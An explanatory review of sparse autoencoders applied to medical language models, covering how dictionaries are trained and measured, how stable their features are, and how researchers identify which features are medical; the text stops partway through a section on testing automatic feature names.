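# Medical features in large language models: finding, counting and steering them with sparse autoencoders

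## Why researchers look inside medical language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. To produce an answer, it computes millions of unlabelled intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the numbers using only a few of its many units at a time. Each unit is a feature, and some features respond to medical ideas such as a disease, a drug, a symptom or the urgency of a case. Since about 2024, researchers have looked for such features in models that handle medical text and images, and have tried to change the models' answers by strengthening or suppressing the features.

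Language models can do well at medicine, so weakness is not why researchers look inside them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2026, accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which language models question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. These were simulations, and no specialists took part. Most of the ability seems to come from the language models themselves, since OpenAI's GPT-5, alone and with a short prompt, reached 78.9% on the hard cases,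 according to TechCrunch reporting cited in UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

Researchers worry that a good score can hide cases where a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. In one question, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a defect of the great vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome, and listed the malformed face among its reasons. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the listed concepts changed the answer when deleted,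 and the share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%).

Those figures probably overstate the problem. A sound diagnosis often rests on several clues and still holds when any one of them is removed. The models also changed some answers between identical runs (the least consistent, OpenBioLLM-8B, repeated its answer 73% of the time), so this instability may explain part of the higher figure for wrong answers.

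Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the written reasoning more directly in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They changed a clinically meaningful detail in exam questions and checked whether the model's step-by-step explanation reflected the change. When a question about preventing *acute* mountain sickness was changed to ask about the *chronic* form, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits were reflected in neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians reviewed a sample and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of cases, so the unchanged answers are mostly not errors. But a clinician who uses the explanation to check the answer may be reading about a different question.

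The gap is easier to see with images. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the strongest models of the time on six image benchmarks without showing them the images. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and their reasoning described the missing images in confident detail. A small text-only model trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark then beat all the large models and the radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. Some clues to the answers come from how people write exams. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 306 questions in which the correct option was conspicuously long or specific and evened out the options. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

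A model may defend an answer as firmly without evidence as with it. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested this on 60 Italian exam questions, showing the model either the real image or a blank placeholder. A made-up consensus against the model overturned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one, a gap too small to mean much on 60 questions. Vague doubt overturned more answers when the image was real (62.5% against 51.8%).

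All of these tests examine output, and most of them uncovered the problem. But they required altered questions and second runs, and they reveal little about what the model relied on instead. A clinician who sees only one answer has much less evidence for judging it.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by answering wrongly even though it holds the right information. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a model's written answers caught 45.1% of hazardous cases, although a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly. On an exam, this failure looks the same as ignorance, but the remedy ought to be different because more medical training would add little to a model that already encodes the danger.

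### What researchers hope to gain

Researchers hope to locate medical knowledge inside a model, detect errors before they reach a patient, and correct those errors without retraining the model. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in medicine in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a viewpoint in *JMIR AI*. If a model recommends an unsafe drug, it may have missed an allergy recorded in the prompt or learned a false association in training. The recommendation would read the same in either case, so only the model's internals could show which fault to repair.

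Metzger and colleagues argue that older explanation methods mostly vary the input and watch the output, which gives an engineer little to act on. A model's own account of its reasoning, they add, is only the explanation that seems to fit best. Features might do better because a reviewer could check them against a diagnosis. If a model diagnoses acute heart failure, the reviewer could check whether features for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart were active, and would have more confidence if features for a raised blood marker and a weak heartbeat on ultrasound were active too. Metzger and colleagues also suggest that physicians might one day strengthen the features that match a clinical guideline, which they expect to work more reliably than a written instruction.

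The article reports no experiment, and the heart-failure case is hypothetical. For now, it presents sparse autoencoders only as "post hoc auditing tools", and it cautions that an active feature does not establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. People also have to name the features, and they may disagree. One physician might label a feature that responds to chest pain, the ST segment of a heart tracing and troponin as "myocardial infarction", while another might label it "unstable angina". By the article's estimate, training a single autoencoder costs roughly $1,000 to $4,000 in computing, excluding labelling.

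Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) take a stronger position in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They argue that when a model is used as a medical device, evaluating its internals is as necessary as evaluating its answers, partly because regulators increasingly want to know how such a model reaches its decisions.

### The data that recur

Most of the experiments draw on the same few bodies of material:

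- MedQA: multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a short patient story.
- Triage vignettes: brief case descriptions, often by physicians, with an agreed level of urgency or hazard.
- MIMIC-IV: anonymised records from a Boston hospital, including discharge summaries with diagnosis codes.
- MIMIC-CXR: chest X-rays from the same hospital, with the radiologists' reports.

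MedQA is no longer much of a challenge for the best systems. Microsoft AI's health chief, Dominic King, told Reuters that AI now gets "a 100% pass rate" on multiple-choice tests (Lapid, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). Interpretability researchers still use MedQA because every question has a known answer and because they mostly study small open models, which get many of the questions wrong. The whole field is limited because outsiders cannot read the internal numbers of the OpenAI models behind Microsoft's best results, so most evidence about features comes from weaker models than those that outscored physicians.

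### From tokens to word probabilities

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long term such as "pneumothorax" is usually split into several. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries.

The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that at the word "arm" in "chest pain spreading to the left arm" the numbers can come to reflect the chest pain as well. A feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately. Neither step replaces the list. Each computes a change and adds it to what was there:

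$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \Delta$$

Every layer reads from and adds to this running list, which researchers call the residual stream. The values in it for one token at one layer are that token's activation.

After the last layer the model has to turn an activation into a word. It stores one list of weights $u_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. It rescales the final activation $h$, multiplies it entry by entry with each of these lists and adds up the products, which gives every candidate token a score, $z_i = u_i \cdot h$. The scores become probabilities by the formula

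$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Information can therefore be present in an activation and have next to no effect on the answer. It only has to lie in a pattern that leaves the scores for "yes" and "no" about where they were.

### Probes and AUC

Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. They run the model on many labeled texts, such as correct and incorrect medical statements, and save the activations at one layer. They then fit the probe's weights to give correct statements high scores, without changing the model, and test the probe on new statements.

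The standard measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two correct statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The correct statement scores higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC does not show which score should trigger an alarm.

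*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an example from logic. A model must judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and half of the conclusions do not. The model always answers YES, so it is right exactly half the time. A probe on its 18th layer separates valid from faulty conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the model's score for YES minus its score for NO reaches 0.887 without a probe. Most of the information had reached the output, but the answer was useless because YES always scored higher than NO, though by varying margins. A better cut-off on the output scores would recover much of that information without examining the earlier layers.

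The medical evidence is similarly mixed. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four small models to recognise correct answers to MedQA questions. The probes beat two common output checks, the model's uncertainty over its words and its agreement across repeated answers, by 0.06 to 0.11 AUC. They only matched a third check, which asks the model whether the answer was correct and reads the probability of "yes". The probes' AUC dropped by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions, so part of what they had learned was apparently specific to MedQA.

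A probe shows that information can be read from an activation, but the model may not use that information, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Superposition

A probe also requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Recording what each of the model's neurons (the individual numbers in its lists) responds to would avoid this, but it mostly fails. A single neuron might respond to drug doses, French text and dates, while "heart failure" is spread over many neurons.

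One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. In a list of 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, meaning they don't overlap at all, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, so an active concept changes the reading of another by only about 1/64 of its own strength.

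The leaks add up. With $k$ equally strong concepts active, the noise on any one reading is about $\sqrt{k}/64$, which is a harmless 0.07 for 20 concepts but 1 for 4,096, as strong as the signal itself. The arrangement therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time. This is true of most text; a note about a broken hip, for example, is unrelated to most of what a model has learned. The drawback is that every neuron takes part in many directions, so it responds to unrelated things.

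This is still a hypothesis, and there is no independent list of a large model's concepts to check it against. Guided by it, researchers search for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder finds these directions without labels, and they are named afterwards.

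## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first collect a large number of activations. They do this as they would for a probe, by running text through the language model and saving the residual stream at one layer. The autoencoder's encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder then produces an approximation of the original activation from that list.

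Let $x$ be an activation of $n$ numbers and $M$ the number of features, which is usually many times $n$. The full set of features is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. The encoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the detector for one feature. It gives the activation a score by the same multiply-and-add step that the language model uses to score candidate tokens. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ moves each score up or down, and the function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. The decoder computes

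$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of $n$ numbers with length 1. The rebuilt activation is therefore a constant plus a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Training adjusts all these weights to lower the loss

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original and the copy. The second is a penalty for using features, and $\lambda$ sets its size. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an autoencoder with no penalty could reproduce its input without separating anything, while too large a penalty discards information. Neither term refers to medicine or to any other kind of meaning.

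### A worked example

In this invented example, an activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four features. Four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions, so the fever direction overlaps with the directions for chest pain and sweating. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions to detect the features and has no biases. The activation is $x = (4, 3, 1)$.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength if the top two stay | Strength with an L1 penalty |
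|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Breathlessness | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sweating | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt activation | | | (4, 3, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |

Keeping the two highest scores gives the rebuilt activation (4, 3, 0). The reconstruction error, the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, is (0, 0, 1). Its squared length is 1, and that of the whole activation is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, so the rebuilt activation keeps about 96% of the squared length. But it loses the only part that represented sweating, which can point to a heart attack in a patient with chest pain.

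Overlap between directions can also give a feature a score when it is absent. An activation that contains only fever, at strength 5, is (−3, 0, 4). Fever correctly scores 5, but sweating scores 4. Keeping both scores would rebuild the third number as 4 + 4, or 8, instead of 4. The detectors therefore need to differ from the directions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) starts each detector as a copy of its direction and lets the two diverge during training.

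### How the versions keep features few

Early autoencoders used ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of all the strengths. The last column of the table shows the result for $\lambda = 2$. Lowering sweating from 1 to 0 adds 1 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 2, so the feature disappears. Lowering chest pain from 4 to 3 changes the error and the penalty by the same amounts, so the penalty also weakens the features that remain. Researchers call this shrinkage, and here it triples the squared error.

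JumpReLU avoids this by giving each feature a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 2, chest pain and breathlessness keep their full strengths of 4 and 3. The penalty is now a fixed amount for each active feature, regardless of its strength. This makes training harder, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the ordinary method of following the slope of the loss can't adjust the threshold. Researchers therefore use an artificial slope when a score is very close to the threshold. McDougall and colleagues also penalize the difference between the number of active features and a target, which lets them choose the sparsity in advance.

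TopK is a simpler method that keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. However, it allows as many features for a comma as for a diagnosis. Some features may also never reach the top $k$ and so never be trained. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) adds a small loss term to reduce the number of these dead features.

All three approaches reward an autoencoder for using few features, which can distort what it learns. In feature splitting, a narrow dictionary might have one feature for infection where a wider one has separate features for pneumonia, sepsis and urinary infection. The difference is mostly in the level of detail. Feature absorption is a more serious problem. If "pneumonia" activates both a general infection feature and a specific pneumonia feature, the autoencoder is using two features where one would do. It can use just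 one by building the general infection direction into the pneumonia feature and leaving the infection feature off. Anyone who then used the infection feature to find infected patients would miss those with pneumonia.

Matryoshka training, named after the nesting dolls, works against this. It adds up the reconstruction losses of several nested groups of features:

$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

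Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the activation rebuilt from only the first $m$ features. The first group must reconstruct the activation without the later features, so its features become broad, and later features add detail. A general infection feature in the first group must therefore still activate on pneumonia, even if a later feature is specific to pneumonia. The developers' post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reduced absorption as the benefit of this loss. McDougall and colleagues still list whether Matryoshka training resolves splitting as an open question.

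### Measuring a dictionary

Researchers mostly report three numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, which is 2 for the single token in the example. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the copy reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x-\hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

Loss recovered tests whether the language model can still work with the copy. Researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the chosen layer, let the model run on, and measure its cross-entropy (CE), a score that rises as the model gives the actual next token less probability. They compare this with the normal score and with the score when the layer's activations are all zero:

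$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{copy}} - CE_{\text{normal}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{normal}}}$$

If a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when a layer is zeroed, and is 2.4 when the autoencoder's copy is used instead, the loss recovered is 95%. This measure makes autoencoders look better than they are because zeroing a layer does so much damage. In one set of runs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%. Both were barely sparse, with more than 1,700 features active per token.

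These numbers don't measure whether the features mean anything. McDougall and colleagues write that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of quality for autoencoders or their features.

### A dictionary for medical text only

Most dictionaries are trained on general text, and a fixed number of features has to cover everything in it, so they capture common patterns and miss rarer ones. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. A dictionary might miss a rare disease in the same way, so O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on medical text alone.

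O'Neill and colleagues used a collection of about 195,000 exam and research questions, or some 50 million tokens. About 94% of the questions come from MedMCQA, a set from medical entrance exams, and 10,200 come from MedQA. They put each question, its options, the answer and any explanation into a uniform format, partly so that fewer of the dictionary's features would represent layout. They then trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. For the larger model, they tried widths from 16,384 to about a million features, with target L0 values from 20 to about 650.

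At every level of sparsity, the medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, Google's general dictionaries for the same models, and recovered more of the loss.

The features also looked more medical. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it, and a model then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that were predicted, and its maximum is 1. Descriptions for infectious mononucleosis and for the femur in orthopaedic injuries scored 1.00, while those for taste sensations scored 0.94 and hair cells in the ear 0.91. The examples from Gemma Scope include features for the word "often" (0.98), forms of "get" (0.99) and the articles "a" and "an" (0.94), although one is for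 images in medical contexts (0.91).

A high F1 score shows that a feature is predictable, but a feature for the word "get" is predictable too. Some of the medical examples are also less clinical than they look. A "lapse" feature (0.97) responds to both heart valve prolapse and uterine prolapse, which share little except the word. The two sets of scores also come from dictionaries of different widths, with about 65,000 features in the medical one and 32,000 in Gemma Scope.

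O'Neill and colleagues also examined the reconstruction error. If a linear formula can predict the error from the original activation, the dictionary has probably missed learnable directions. The medical dictionaries' errors were smaller than Gemma Scope's and less predictable in this way. O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs.

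That conclusion is too strong. Their last measure is how much of the original activation remains unexplained after the linear prediction of the error is added to the copy. They report a higher value for the medical dictionaries, so by their own definition, Gemma Scope plus a linear correction comes closer to the original than the medical dictionary plus its own correction. Yet they also describe the medical dictionaries' nonlinear remainder as smaller, and it is hard to see how both can be true.

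A more basic weakness of the main comparison is that it uses medical text, which favours the medical dictionary. That advantage is real for someone who only wants to read medical text, but it may come partly from the exam format, which hospital notes don't share. The features were also scored on 49 million tokens of the same collection, nearly all of it, and training had used 49 million as well, so the scores come largely from text used to train the dictionaries. This matters most for the widest dictionary, which had fewer than 50 training tokens per feature. A test on discharge summaries from a hospital outside the collection would be much more convincing.

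The paper's discussion states that steering experiments, in which researchers strengthen or suppress features to change the model's output, confirmed "more precise and effective control". Neither the body nor the appendices report such an experiment. The paper provides good evidence that specialised training improves the reconstruction of medical exam text, but none that the resulting features are better for correcting a model.

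### The open dictionaries in use now

Few medical researchers train their own dictionaries. Many download one, and the main choices are now Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025 (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). It covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, including the versions tuned to follow instructions. Dictionary widths range from about 16,000 to a million features. Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes.

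Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026. It covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with TopK autoencoders that keep 50 or 100 features. For six of the models, the Qwen Team trained the autoencoders on the base version, before instruction tuning. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers dictionaries, trained on public text, for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

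All of them fail to rebuild a good part of each activation, and the headline figure can hide how much. In many models a few tokens have enormous activations that lie almost entirely along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an autoencoder can explain nearly all the variance just by rebuilding that direction well. If it holds a share $w$ of the variance and its own error is negligible, then

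$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

If the dominant direction holds 90% of the variance ($w = 0.9$) and the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly, leaving 3% of the total variance unexplained means missing 30% of the variance in the other directions. The worst case in the experiments was an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

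Delisle and Tan also measured the public dictionaries on Wikipedia text. These are their figures for one middle layer of each:

| Dictionary | Model and layer | Width | L0 | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 16k | 127 | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, 13 | 16k | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 32k | 32 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
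| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-8B-Base, 18 | 64k | 100 | 27.7% | 28.3% |

The Qwen-Scope row leaves out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, which the Qwen Team also filtered out in training. With those tokens included, the autoencoder for an early layer did slightly worse than a constant guess. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope are about equal outside the dominant direction, although Gemma Scope 2 looks more than twice as good on overall variance.

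The losses are similar in medical use. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstruction errors of about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 and 34% for Qwen-Scope at layer 31. The Qwen-Scope error may be partly due to the study using an instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with a dictionary that was made for the base model.

Even a small reconstruction error can make the language model much worse at predicting text. O'Neill and colleagues recount a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

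### Different starts, different features

An autoencoder begins training with random weights. If the features already exist in the model, these starting weights should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its detector and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means identical.

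Separate training runs shared only 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. With nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. Runs with wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training raised the fraction. Autoencoders that used ReLU with an L1 penalty learned more consistent features across runs than those that used TopK.

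At least one of the unshared features was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Failing to find a feature for sepsis is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one, since training the autoencoder from a different random start might have produced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

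Unstable features, which may not reappear when the autoencoder is trained again, seem to matter less than stable ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so different runs seem to divide up that region differently.

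The dominant direction also explains a result from Delisle and Tan that seems to contradict this. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsen when a feature is set to zero, and in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. Many different combinations of features can rebuild the dominant direction, and each run learns a different one. Within a combination, the parts that point in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature upsets this balance and makes the predictions much worse, so the feature ranks high even though it doesn't represent anything.

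The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, excluding features aligned with this direction from the ranking works about as well. The two Gemma 2 models barely had the problem, which is reassuring for medical work that uses them. Even with this fix, only 44–68% of all features in a dictionary recurred.

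Instability between training runs weakens a claim about a single feature much more than a claim about a region of activation space. Repeating a finding on a second dictionary, trained from a different initialization, is a sensible precaution. Gemma Scope 2 makes this possible at some layers, for one combination of width and L0.

### Are the neurons already legible?

A more radical objection is that nobody needs a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense as they are. Cammarata had helped to find some of that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to be a way of storing the car feature for later layers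 to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

The same image model, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames its architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

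Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative sides. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of unrelated functions to neurons expanding to detect related patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

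If this is right, neurons have a large practical advantage because they come with the model. They need no further training and are the same for everyone who downloads the model, so the problem of random starts disappears. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers some independent support. It examines transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a feed-forward step instead of rebuilding an activation, and finds that many of their features are "neurons in disguise".

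The percentages are uncertain, as Cammarata acknowledges. They depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job, and the samples examined closely were small. Cammarata's case also concerns neurons inside the feed-forward steps, while most medical studies use dictionaries that decompose the residual stream, the running total that all the layers have added to. That total can be a mixture even when every neuron contributing to it has a clear job. Several neurons can also share a job, so "heart failure" could be spread over dozens of interpretable neurons. A dictionary might then be a convenient way to group these neurons, even if superposition is the wrong reason for training one.

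## Which features count as medical, and what share they make up

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered features without names, and researchers decide afterwards which are medical. They check whether a feature fires on medical text but not on other text, whether it matches experts' labels, or whether a language model gives it a medical name that passes a test. These methods pick out different features. Partly for that reason, nobody seems to have published a count of the medical features in a general dictionary, and the percentages in papers measure something narrower.

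### Contrasting medical with non-medical text

The simplest method needs only two sets of prompts, one medical and one non-medical. In a study of why models triage differently in multiple-choice and free-text formats, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used 60 patient messages as the medical set. The other set was 30 messages about everyday matters, such as feeding a Labrador puppy, rescuing a dense sourdough loaf and planning two weeks in Tokyo. These were in the same conversational voice as the patient messages. Without that match, the contrast would also pick out features for informal first-person writing.

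For each prompt $p$ they took a feature's highest activation on any token, $a_f(p)$, and scored the feature by the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(f) = \underset{\text{medical}}{\text{mean}}\; a_f(p) \;-\; \underset{\text{non-medical}}{\text{mean}}\; a_f(p)$$

A feature also had to fire, with an activation above 1.0, on at least 70% of the medical prompts (42 of 60) and at most 10% of the others (3 of 30). Of the features that passed this filter, the three with the highest scores at each layer were kept.

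This filter finds features for medicine in general. A feature for heart attacks would fail it, however precise, because it would fire on only a handful of the 60 cases. The 10% limit is also loose with so few prompts, since a feature that fires on a fifth of all everyday messages would still meet it about one time in eight. Comparing the two sets also can't separate medicine from anything else that differs between them, such as pain, worry or bad news. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge as a weakness that they selected the features on the same 60 cases they went on to study.

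The three features for the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, were reused from an earlier and more careful comparison. It compared exam questions on medical subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, with questions on subjects such as philosophy and world religions, in English, Spanish and French. Switching these features off lowered the model's accuracy on the medical questions but not on the others, which is good evidence that the model uses them for medicine. However, the three features fired on only 30, 44 and 26 of the 60 triage cases, so two of them would have failed the 70% test.

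Their strongest activations suggest that the three features respond to body parts and test results. One fires most strongly on "right" in a sentence about a tender right lower belly, another on "blood" in "white blood cell count", and the third on "neck" in a remark about neck muscles and breathing. Some patients never mention these things, which may be why none of the features fired on a text about a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure who needed to see a doctor within two days or make an emergency visit. The absence of a medical feature's activation is therefore poor evidence that a text isn't medical.

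The ranking also has no clear cutoff, so the number of medical features depends on where one stops counting. Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured how much the selected features' activations changed when only the answer format changed. A purely clinical feature's activations should stay the same. In Gemma 3 4B, this measure was 0.006 for the top three features and 0.153 for the top twenty. Features lower in the ranking are still associated with medical text but respond more to format.

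### Matching features to expert labels

Researchers can use texts labelled by experts to search for features for concepts more specific than medicine in general. They measure every feature on these texts and look for those that vary with the label. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues match features to diagnosis codes, and *Interpretability without actionability* uses physicians' judgements of whether a case is hazardous.

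Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, tested a public Goodfire dictionary of 65,536 features for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Shen used Chia, a dataset in which experts marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse, in the entry criteria of 1,000 clinical trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the feature that detected it best on half of the trials and scored that feature on the other half. Using separate trials for scoring is essential because, with 65,536 candidates, some feature will fit almost any label by luck on the trials used to choose it.

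The chosen features reached an F1 score above 0.5 for 58 of the 167 attributes and above 0.7 for 28. For the other two-thirds or so of the attributes, no single feature was even a moderately good detector. The model may still represent those attributes, since the dictionary could have split an attribute across several features or missed it.

### Automatic names

Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so language models name most of them. O'Neill and colleagues gave the naming model example texts from every tenth of a feature's activation range, with the peak tokens marked, plus the words that the feature makes the studied model more likely to write. Many projects use only the examples that activate a feature most strongly. This takes less work, but a feature can respond to one clear thing at its peak and to a mixture of things at lower activations.

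Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, named all 36,864 features of a dictionary for the small model SmolLM2 by showing GPT-5-mini the 16 strongest contexts of each. They then arranged the descriptions on a map by similarity of meaning. A count by topic could start from this map, but their case study concerns punctuation and interface symbols. Counting would also be awkward because each feature would have to be classed as medical or not, including one whose description covers file extensions, command words, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

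A name is more useful if someone has tested it. Shen showed a language model six passages on which a feature was active and six on which it was not, and had it propose two names. A second model then saw only the names and twelve new passages, six of each kind in random order, and picked out those that fitted each name. Shen kept the better name and scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for six passages of each kind simplifies to

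$$\text{MCC} = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{(a+b)(12-a-b)}}$$

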